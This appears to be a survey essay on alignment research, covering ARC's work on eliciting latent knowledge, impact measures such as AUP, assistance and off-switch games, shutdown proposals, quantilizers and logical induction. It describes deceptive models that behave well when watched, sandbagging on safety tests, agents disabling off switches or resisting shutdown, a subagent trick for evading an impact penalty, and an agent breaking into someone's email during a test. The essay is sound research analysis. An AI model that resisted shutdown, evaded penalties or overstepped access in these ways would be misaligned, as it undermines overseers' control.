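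ARC hoped to use such arguments for anomaly detection. A formal explanation of why the video normally shows a diamond would let a program detect cases that the explanation did not cover.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presented the center's first empirical paper, which compared ways to estimate how often a language model produces a rare output. ARC then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks, and in 2025 it adopted a more concrete goal, matching random sampling. If there is time to run a network $n$ times, averaging the results gives an expected squared error of $\mathrm{Var}/n$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the outputs. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an estimate based on the network's structure can do at least as well in the same time, given a suitable explanation of that structure:

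$$\text{average of } (\text{estimate} - \text{true value})^2 \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}}{n}.$$

Such an estimate must be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not fully defined. Roughly, it must never assume that a network's unexamined behaviour resembles the behaviour people have examined. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, an estimate based on sampling would be that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimate would take those hundred results into account, but any conclusion about other inputs would need a further reason. This matters because a deceptive model may behave well on every input that people examine.

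ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for one simple kind of wide network, ARC can estimate the average output more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. But these networks are untrained and have random weights, so they contain no knowledge to elicit.

Progress on the parts closest to ELK has been slower. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), one researcher's account, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner" because nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture. ARC also does not fully understand any non-trivial example of how to identify the structure that training adds to a network.

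Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *returning to arc* (Christiano, 2026), he describes two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanations is practical. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He calls the bet falsifiable and thinks that if it fails, ARC may well find out within six to twelve months. ARC's original approach to ELK had no comparable test.

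### A measurable problem in place of the hard one

ARC and the experimenters have both moved to problems that they can score. Supporters of this approach can point to findings that the game on paper did not provide. The probes showed that a model's activations can hold correct answers while the model gives wrong ones, and the Alice experiment showed how easily a probe can detect an opinion instead of the truth. Many current failures also involve facts that people could check if they knew where to look.

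Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the contrast-consistent search paper, proposes extending this approach in *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026) by training an AI assistant to turn questions about a model into programs that anyone can run. To check whether a model deliberately underperforms in safety tests, a program could give it 20 tasks with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation, then compare the quality of its answers. Steinhardt conjectures that every well-defined question about overseeing a model can be turned into such a program, including whether the model has an objective it would not admit to. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind likewise describe giving up ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to work on problems where they can measure progress.

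The objection is that such measurements leave out what made ELK hard. Whenever researchers have an answer key, a direct translator and a simulation of those researchers give the same answers, so detection scores could rise for years without researchers learning which of the two a method had found. A stricter test would train a reporter on labels from people who share a mistaken belief, then check whether its answers match theirs or those of experts. This design is close to weak-to-strong generalization, and it would still leave out facts that no expert could grasp.

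The failures are more informative than the successes. A probe that detects Alice's opinion instead of the truth has failed on a problem much easier than the vault, so there is little reason to trust it there. The successes with quirky models support only the weaker hope that networks will often learn to report honestly.

Christiano now defends both kinds of work. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and regards ARC as a backup for that case. But he thinks he undervalued scientific understanding in 2016, and that it should now make up the large majority of alignment research.

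## Impact measures: tested early and cheaply, then left behind

ELK is hard to test because nobody knows the correct answers in the cases that matter most. Impact measures, which penalize an agent for side effects, are easier to test, at least in a small simulated world, because researchers can count what the agent broke. By 2019, researchers had tested several of them on problems small enough for an ordinary computer. By 2022, one of the leading proposers had concluded that impact measures would not help to align very powerful AI.

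### A world with the machine switched off

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were concerned with simple goals in the hands of a powerful AI. Shutting down the internet, for example, would be one way to filter spam from an email account. Instead of adding a safety rule for every possible disaster, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed subtracting a general penalty:

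$$U = u - \mu R.$$

Here $u$ is the AI's score on its task, $R$ is its impact on the world, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Impact is the difference between the world with the AI and the world in which it never came on. To measure it, the designers choose millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $X$ means that the AI came on and $V$ is one possible set of values for all these facts, then one version of the penalty is

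$$R = \max_V \left| P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \text{not } X) \right|.$$

An AI could hardly take over the world without shifting some of these probabilities. But serving an undecided voter apricots instead of biscuits should count as low impact even if it happens to swing a close election, because nobody could have predicted that result.

Although the paper reported no experiments, it described a practical difficulty with choosing $\mu$. Designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But the range of values that are both safe and useful might be very narrow or nonexistent, so one small adjustment could take the AI from idle to dangerous.

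### Measuring lost options

The next two proposals measured impact by what the agent could still do afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalised an agent for making possible states of the world harder to reach. Let $R(x;s)$ be the reachability of state $s$ from state $x$, which is 1 if the agent is already there, lower if $s$ takes many steps to reach, and 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, averaging over all the states in the set $\mathcal{S}$:

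$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\left(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\right).$$

Suppose a room contains three vases, each intact or broken, which makes eight possible states. For simplicity, a state counts as 1 if the agent can reach it at all. With every vase intact, the agent can reach all eight. Breaking one vase puts four of them out of reach, for a penalty of 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking all three leaves only one state within reach, for a penalty of 7/8. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to avoid breaking the others.

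*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures impact using goals instead of states. AUP gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises it for changing how well it could achieve them. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue many goals will probably also protect its ability to pursue one its designers forgot to mention.

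In the version that Turner used in 2020, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

$R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for the task, $n$ is the number of auxiliary goals, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. $Q_i(s,a)$ is how much of goal $i$ the agent could achieve if it took action $a$ now and then pursued only that goal. As with $\mu$, a larger $\lambda$ makes the agent more cautious.

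In this example, an agent can cross a room by a short path that breaks a vase or by a longer path that doesn't. To keep the arithmetic simple, each path in the table is a single action and the values are invented.

| | Do nothing | Short path | Longer path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to put flowers in the vase | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Ability to move the vase to a shelf | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ability to reach the window | 6 | 6 | 8 |
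| Average change from doing nothing | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Reward for the task | 0 | 10 | 8 |

Without a penalty, the agent takes the short path because its reward is 10 rather than 8. With $\lambda = 1$, the short path is worth $10 - 5 = 5$ and the longer one $8 - 1 = 7$, so the agent takes the longer path and the vase stays intact. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the agent still takes the short path and breaks the vase. If $\lambda$ is above 8, both paths have negative value and the agent stays where it is.

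### What to compare with

Both measures need a baseline, and a poor choice can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent penalised for lost options takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

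Comparing with a world where the agent never acted solves this, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But it creates another problem when the agent's job is to rescue a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a continuing impact. The agent therefore collects its reward for the rescue, then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

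Turner and colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that one step. Once the agent has saved the vase, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent has no reason to undo its work. This baseline can miss delayed effects, since a vase placed on the belt is still whole one step later. To catch them, researchers simulate what would happen over the following steps if the agent took the action and then stopped, and compare the result with a simulation in which it does nothing from the start.

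Doing nothing isn't always harmless, either. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee in it would spill anyway, so the agent wouldn't be penalized for spilling it.

The two measures also differ in that relative reachability penalises only losses of ability, while AUP penalises gains too. The difference matters when someone tries to switch the agent off. An agent that disables its off switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. AUP counts this as a large change, but a penalty on losses alone does not discourage it.

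### From boxes to living cells

*AI Safety Gridworlds* introduced the first test environment, in which an agent moves around a grid of at most ten squares by ten. A box stands between the agent and its goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route leaves it where the agent could push it back. A score hidden from the agent deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall. Two standard learning algorithms, each trained for a million steps, learned to reach the goal and ignored whether the box could be moved back. This was expected because their reward didn't depend on the box, but the environment gave later researchers a problem with a known right answer.

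Krakovna and colleagues used this environment and added the sushi and vase problems. They scaled the results so that 1 was the best possible behaviour and 0 the unsafe behaviour. In the box problem, agents with no penalty and agents penalised only for being unable to return to the baseline scored 0. Agents penalised using relative reachability or AUP scored close to 1. With the step-by-step baseline, both methods also did well on the other two problems.

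However, the researchers set the strength of the penalty by trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 and keeping whichever gave the best hidden score. The designers of a real system would have no such score, so the experiments did not address Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about choosing $\mu$.

Turner and colleagues compared the methods on five small grids, including one with an off switch. AUP behaved well on all five, relative reachability on three, and an agent with no penalty on two. They credited AUP's advantage over relative reachability to its baseline and to penalising gains, and expected relative reachability to pass all five with both changes. The comparison is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for replacing states with goals. In one environment, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

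Relative reachability was hard to scale up because its exact form needs the reachability of every state from every other state, which Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged was impractical beyond gridworlds. AUP needs only an estimate for each auxiliary goal. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it on SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. SafeLife has billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier grids. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells, but its reward ignores fragile green patterns nearby. The researchers measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

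The experiment used a single auxiliary goal, which came from a small network trained to compress each view of the game into one number. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells in marked areas | 28% | Higher |
| The same, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
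| The same, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

An agent with a simpler penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the tasks but earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, that agent usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. Each AUP run took about 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 without the AUP penalty, so a university group could do many runs.

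These are good results for a method with no information about which cells mattered, but the researchers couldn't fully explain them. On the small grids, adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects, which fits the theory that random goals together cover the one the designers forgot. In SafeLife, however, a single goal worked well, and using four or eight made the results worse. The agent's behavior was also still sensitive to the strength of the penalty. Raising the penalty's final value from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving.

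### The objections

By then, researchers had raised doubts that better simulation scores could not settle. Turner had started a discussion in 2019, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, to collect them. One contributor worried that in the real world, facts nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules, would dominate any measure that did not draw on human values. Another worry was that small actions have large, unpredictable consequences. Taking a different route to work might change who is born, so strictly speaking no action has a low impact. But if the measure ignores unpredictable effects, an agent might have a reason to cause harm by unpredictable means.

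Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought it would be hard to design an impact measure that didn't depend on human values, prevented every catastrophe and still left the AI useful.

A contributor suggested testing impact measures on something like Atari games to find out how serious their problems were. SafeLife was such a test, and it showed that AUP could work in a large, chaotic environment. It was a weaker test of how impact measures handle irrelevant facts, because the game has only a few kinds of cell and nothing comparable to the countless air molecules in a real room.

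Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) raised a more specific objection. AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent can build a helper to act for it. Suppose the agent's ability to reach some auxiliary goal would be 6 if it did nothing, and its next action would raise this to 9. The agent could program the helper to hinder it just enough to bring the value back to 6. The agent then incurs no penalty, while the helper is free to change the world. Simulating several steps ahead does not solve the problem, because the agent can program the helper to keep the agent's abilities constant throughout the simulated period and act freely otherwise.

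Armstrong and Levinstein's original measure is less vulnerable to this trick. It compares facts about the world, and a helper that takes over the world changes those facts just as the agent would. Unlike the original, the later measures have a formula that researchers can compute, but AUP lacks this protection.

Turner replied within days with a new version, which penalised the agent for getting better at achieving its own main goal. A helper that made this goal easier to achieve would then raise the penalty, and the agent could not hide that gain without giving it up. Turner gave a 65% chance that, for superhuman agents, this was better than penalising changes in other abilities, but only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe existed at all. Researchers could test both the trick and the reply fairly easily in a gridworld where the agent can build a helper.

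### Why the work slowed

The objections alone do not explain the timing. Most were public by February 2020, before the SafeLife results, and Turner continued to work on low-impact AI until June 2022. The objections were still unresolved in 2023, when *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviewed the proposals and called a formal definition of low impact "elusive".

Turner mainly describes a change of mind about whether success would matter. In 2022, looking back on a PhD, Turner wrote that AUP was "pointless for AGI alignment", though still a striking result, and regretted not having stopped much sooner. Turner had stayed with comfortable, clearly bounded problems, partly because proving new theorems felt good. Another researcher who had left the topic replied that impact measures were not very useful for alignment, except for clearing up confusion.

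One reason to doubt impact measures was that a penalty protects people only if developers use it. Turner had pointed out that if safety depended on these measures, the first developer to set the penalty too low or leave it out could cause a catastrophe. An agent that avoids gaining new abilities may also be less useful, which would give developers a reason to weaken the penalty.

Turner discussed the move to language models later, writing in 2024 that the original research had assumed a longer route to powerful AI, through robots and agents trained in simulated games. A robot that breaks vases because nobody told it not to now seemed "quaint" to Turner, since a system built on a language model would understand what its owner wanted. But ChatGPT appeared five months after Turner stopped this work, and Turner's regrets in 2022 were not about language models. The move to language models therefore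 better explains why few others took up impact measures than why Turner stopped.

Departures mattered more because so few people worked on impact measures. Researchers published very little about them in the five years after Armstrong first suggested the idea, and most later progress came from two groups. When people in a field that small decide that a method won't matter for powerful AI, work can nearly stop even though no experiment has failed.

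### Permissions instead of penalties

Side effects are still a problem with language models. The agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test broke into a software maintainer's email to complete its assigned challenge. A model can understand that people would object to an action and still take it. Access to someone's email also makes many other goals easier to achieve, and AUP was designed to penalise that kind of gain.

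Developers mostly deal with such risks by restricting what an agent may do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes several methods. Progent gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR blocks actions that are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, lets tools be labeled as read-only or potentially destructive, but these labels are advisory and don't prevent an agent from using the tool. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which studies why small agents repeat failed actions, warns that an agent that keeps trying new actions may do more damage than one that gets stuck. It recommends keeping step limits and asking for confirmation before actions with side effects.

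Like relative reachability, POLAR focuses on actions that cannot be undone. But these methods require somebody to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary. Deciding in advance is more practical for a software agent than for a robot, because a developer can inspect the list of tools the agent uses to act. It works less well for a tool that can run any program, since no short label covers everything it might do.

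*SafeAgent* (2025) also returns to the trade-off between safety and usefulness. It points out that an agent that ends every task immediately would be 100% safe but useless, much like the SafeLife agent that stopped moving. The researchers checked by hand whether their safer agents still completed their tasks. One small model's success rate on one set of tasks rose from 40% to 92%, so making an agent safer doesn't always make it less useful.

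At least one recent method builds directly on AUP. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept the comparison with a cautious default action but replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers. One overseer might be a smaller language model that rates whether a change to a program goes beyond the request. If $q_i(s,a)$ is overseer $i$'s score for action $a$ and $a_0$ is the default, the penalty is

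$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \right|.$$

This avoids the need to learn how well an agent could achieve each auxiliary goal, which would be difficult for an agent that writes software. It also helps with the objection about air molecules, because a language model can already partly predict which changes people care about. However, the penalty now depends on the overseers' judgement, whereas AUP worked in SafeLife with a random auxiliary goal.

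Overman and Bayati also found a way to choose the strength of the penalty. After each action, someone or something records a loss $\ell_t$, which in the simplest case is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it did not. The strength then changes according to

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designers will accept and $\eta$ controls the size of each adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 1$, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.95 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05. The increases and decreases balance when one action in twenty causes harm. If the default action is safe, the long-run rate of harm will not exceed the target, even if the agent faces situations chosen to cause trouble.

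In tests on software repairs, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned. In text-based games that reward unethical choices, the method substantially reduced violations while the agent kept earning reward. In both cases, the rates of harm closely matched the targets.

The method becomes more cautious only after somebody recognises harm that has already happened. That suits frequent mistakes that people can repair, but it offers much less protection against a single irreversible mistake by a powerful AI, the danger that led Armstrong and Levinstein to propose a penalty.

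## Proposals for idealised agents: assistance games, shutdown, quantilizers and logical induction

Researchers could turn the formulas for impact measures into grid-world experiments within a year or two. Some other proposals from the same period describe ideal reasoners, and it is less obvious how to test them. The first large test of assistance games came nine years after they were proposed. Researchers tried one approach to the shutdown problem on language models in 2026. Developers already use something close to a quantilizer, while logical induction remains a theoretical result.

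### A helper that does not know the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defined what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of $\theta$ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person.

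Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that saw this might infer a strong liking for paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that the person has little preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

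*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to press the switch. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to its plan being worth +1 to the person and 0.4 to its being worth −2, and the person knows which is true.

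| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | $0.6(1) + 0.4(-2) = -0.2$ |
| Switch itself off | $0$ |
| Defer to the person | $0.6(1) + 0.4(0) = 0.6$ |

Deferring is best because the person allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad. The person's decision is evidence about whether the plan is good, so the robot has a reason to defer even if it places no special value on the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

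People make mistakes, however. Suppose the plan is good with probability 0.9, so acting at once is worth 0.7. Deferring to someone who makes the wrong decision with probability $e$ is worth

$$0.9(1-e) - 0.2e = 0.9 - 1.1e.$$

If $e$ is more than about 18%, the robot does better by disabling the switch. Sometimes it should, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. But a robot might wrongly treat a competent adult as if they were the toddler. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Carey that a robot with mistaken beliefs about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even inside an assistance game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a later finding that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

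*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic problem that the argument applies only to an agent already trying to serve the person. The argument therefore depends on training producing an agent with that aim, and on the agent having an accurate enough picture of the person.

### From ten goals to $10^{400}$

For years, computation was the obstacle to testing assistance games. Each action affects both the world and what the robot will learn about $\theta$, so the robot has to plan for all the beliefs it might come to hold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this two-player problem reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, which is exponentially easier but still very hard. Designers also need a model of how people behave, whereas RLHF, a simpler alternative, needs only people's judgements of outputs. Earlier experiments used small grids, unrealistic tasks such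 as collecting lemons, and about ten or fewer possible goals.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies assistance in the block-building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed or broke early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero instead uses a network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, then chooses a move by running a search like AlphaZero's on these predictions.

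The researchers trained the assistant with a simulated person and compared eight ways to simulate that person. Simulations that acted almost optimally built much faster than real people, predicted real behaviour poorly and produced the worst assistants. The best simulations combined planning with imitation of recorded players.

With AssistanceZero's help, the simulated person needed 179 actions instead of 245 to build a house, and the assistant built about a quarter of it. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper saved only four actions. In another test, 16 people each built a house alone and with three assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

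This is good evidence that assistance games can produce useful helpers in a complicated world. It doesn't show that they beat RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues left out a full RLHF comparison, partly because a Minecraft move is hard to judge in isolation. The experiment also provides little evidence about safety, because the assistant had no off switch to disable. Researchers could add an off switch, train the assistant with a poor model of the builder and see whether it still accepted correction.

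Laidlaw and colleagues sketched a version for language models but did not test it. One model would play a user with a particular task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user, because the judge would have access to the real task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to language-model agents that ask clarifying questions. The assistant's internal model of the user differs from the simulated user it interacts with, which is a small version of the mismatch that worried Carey.

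Theorists are still working on how to compute solutions to assistance games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms with proven guarantees for repeated games. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for a class of games in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in one step.

### Paying an agent not to care

Work on shutdown started from the worry that an agent might not be trying to serve anyone. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. A capable AI could take control of the detonator, so Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the detonator goes off.

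In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined this idea using a shutdown button. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds the same behaviour into any new agents it creates, and otherwise pursues its goal.

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to staying on and 0 to shutting down. It would give up almost 10 to block its shutdown button. Utility indifference adds 10 to the utility of shutting down, so the agent gains nothing by blocking the button or by pressing it. But the agent also has no reason to maintain the button. If maintaining it reduces the agent's utility by 0.1, the agent gets 9.9 by maintaining the button and 10 by letting it break, whether or not anyone would have pressed it.

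Soares and colleagues found that none of the proposals they considered met all the requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open". They showed this by analysis, without building an agent.

### Preferences with gaps

The theorems that make shutdown look hard assume that the agent has complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, tried to avoid the difficulty by dropping this assumption. Thornley's proposed agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it shuts down after the same length of time.

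Offered two coins in a short run or three in a long one, this agent picks at random. If the long run offers 30 coins, it still picks at random, whereas an indifferent agent would switch to the long run for a single extra coin. No utility function $u$ can describe these choices. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be short runs with one and two coins, and let $L$ be a long run. Treating the lack of preference as equal utility would give

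$$u(S_1) = u(L) = u(S_2),$$

but the agent prefers $S_2$ to $S_1$.

Thornley argues that such an agent would never give up anything to change when it shuts down, and so would not resist shutdown. This step needs further assumptions. One is that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give up anything to make one of them more likely.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, turned the idea into a reward that a small agent could learn from. The agent plays the same grid many times, and on run $i$ a coin of value $c$ earns

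$$\lambda^{\,N-(i-1)/k}\,\frac{c}{m}.$$

$N$ is the number of times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Suppose $\lambda = 0.9$, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen seven long runs and three short ones. Its next reward is multiplied by $0.9^2 = 0.81$ if it chooses a long run and by $0.9^{-2} \approx 1.23$ if it chooses a short one. The agent cannot tell which run it is on, so it cannot alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as possible each time.

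In the main grid, pressing a button delayed shutdown. Agents with an ordinary reward almost always pressed it, while the new agents pressed it about half the time. On a measure of neutrality where 1 is an even split, the new agents scored 0.99 and the ordinary agents 0.20. The new agents collected 90% of the coin value available in a run of the chosen length, and the ordinary agents collected 94%.

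In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the test to neural networks and language models. Their post of the same name describes training two eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, on 2,048 multiple-choice problems. They then tested the models on a different kind of problem, in which a model could sacrifice some of its score to make a later shutdown more likely. After training, the average probability of making this trade fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama.

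The training had only rewarded random choices between fixed run lengths, so the result supports Thornley's prediction that such training would also make agents less willing to give something up to delay shutdown. But the models were choosing from a list and faced no real shutdown. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown in control problems where doing so had no downside or improved its score.

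Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutral agents perform badly when a longer run is worth much more. If pressing the delay button gave access to a thousand coins, a neutral agent would still press it only half the time. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it counts only the coins available in a run of the chosen length. Thornley and colleagues reply that deployed agents will choose between uncertain prospects, where a neutral agent need not act at random. Cullen and colleagues plan to test usefulness in the ordinary sense.

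Cullen and colleagues also point out that many rival shutdown proposals are hard to implement with machine learning or to test on current agents. Thornley's idea had an advantage because it came with a reward function.

### Choosing from the top of the pile

Quantilizers address a different weakness of ideal agents, their search for the highest score however strange the result. MIRI announced the proposal, by its researcher Jessica Taylor, in *New paper* (2015). The announcement gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash.

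A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as the strategies human traders might use. It ranks them by expected profit and picks at random from the best fraction $q$. If $p(a)$ is the ordinary probability of action $a$, the quantilizer's probability is at most $p(a)/q$. For any harm that is never negative, it follows that

$$\text{expected harm} \le \frac{1}{q} \times \text{ordinary expected harm}.$$

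Suppose an agent can choose among 10,000 trading strategies, and only the most profitable one would crash the market. An agent that maximises profit will choose it. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks at random from the best 100, so the chance of a crash is 1%. With $q = 0.0001$, it always picks the most profitable strategy and crashes the market, just as the maximiser does.

The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions separately with $q = 0.1$, the bound on harm grows by a factor of $10^{10}$. Quantilizing whole plans would work better, but it requires a trustworthy distribution over plans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where such a distribution would come from. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilizing agents whose reward signal may be wrong, and leaves open how such an agent could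 adjust its threshold.

Developers often use a similar method called best-of-$n$ sampling. A language model generates $n$ answers, and a scoring system picks the best. Khan and colleagues used it to make their AI debaters more persuasive. The chance of picking a particular answer can't exceed the chance that it appears among the $n$ samples, which is at most $n$ times its probability in a single sample. Expected harm is therefore at most $n$ times that of a single sample, the same bound as for a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$.

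Best-of-$n$ sampling tests whether limited selection produces useful results, and it often does. Experiments also need to check whether a model's ordinary behaviour is safe enough that harm would stay rare even after selection multiplied its rate. The bound on that increase is proved mathematically and needs no experiment. If a model gives a disastrous answer one time in a million, choosing the best of 100 could raise the rate to one in 10,000, and a test with a thousand questions would probably miss it. A more informative experiment would plant harmful, high-scoring answers at a known rate, then compare a quantilizer with a model trained to maximise the score.

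Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues against pursuing this kind of limited optimisation because it restricts an agent's planning in every situation, and DeepMind does not expect the added safety to justify the loss in performance.

### A market in mathematical claims

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs, but real reasoners don't. Someone who hasn't calculated the billionth digit of $\pi$ might sensibly put the chance that it is 7 at 10%, even though the digit is fixed.

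*Logical Induction* (2016), by researchers at MIRI, presents an algorithm that assigns such probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain it with a stock market analogy in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). A share in a statement pays \$1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and its price on day $n$ is the reasoner's probability that day. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

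Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing statements of a certain form at 50 cents, and all of them are true. A trader who notices the pattern can buy a share in each and gain 50 cents whenever one is proved. To prevent unlimited profits, the reasoner must eventually raise its prices, often long before it could prove the statements. If the digits of $\pi$ look random to every fast trader, pricing each possible value of a digit at 10 cents leaves nothing to exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues derived many other properties from the same criterion, including that logical inductors come to trust their own reasoning.

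The algorithm has to set prices against an ever-growing list of possible traders, which makes it far too slow to use. This mattered little for MIRI's purposes, because MIRI was studying how an agent could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Such an agent needs sensible beliefs about calculations it can't finish, and before logical induction, researchers had no satisfactory account of what those beliefs would be. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which builds on the result, calls it "the crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature".

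No experiment could refute the logical induction theorem, because it has been proved and concerns profits over unlimited time. Logical induction is at the "formalised" stage on the test scale, and its creators were not trying to take it further.

### What a proof cannot check

One defence of such work is Soares and Fallenstein's comparison with chess. Shannon's description of perfect play was valuable, although no computer could carry it out, because it gave programmers something to approximate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend the off-switch game by comparing it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple model meant to represent many complicated situations. Theory can also make some experiments unnecessary, as when Soares and colleagues found the flaw in utility indifference on paper.

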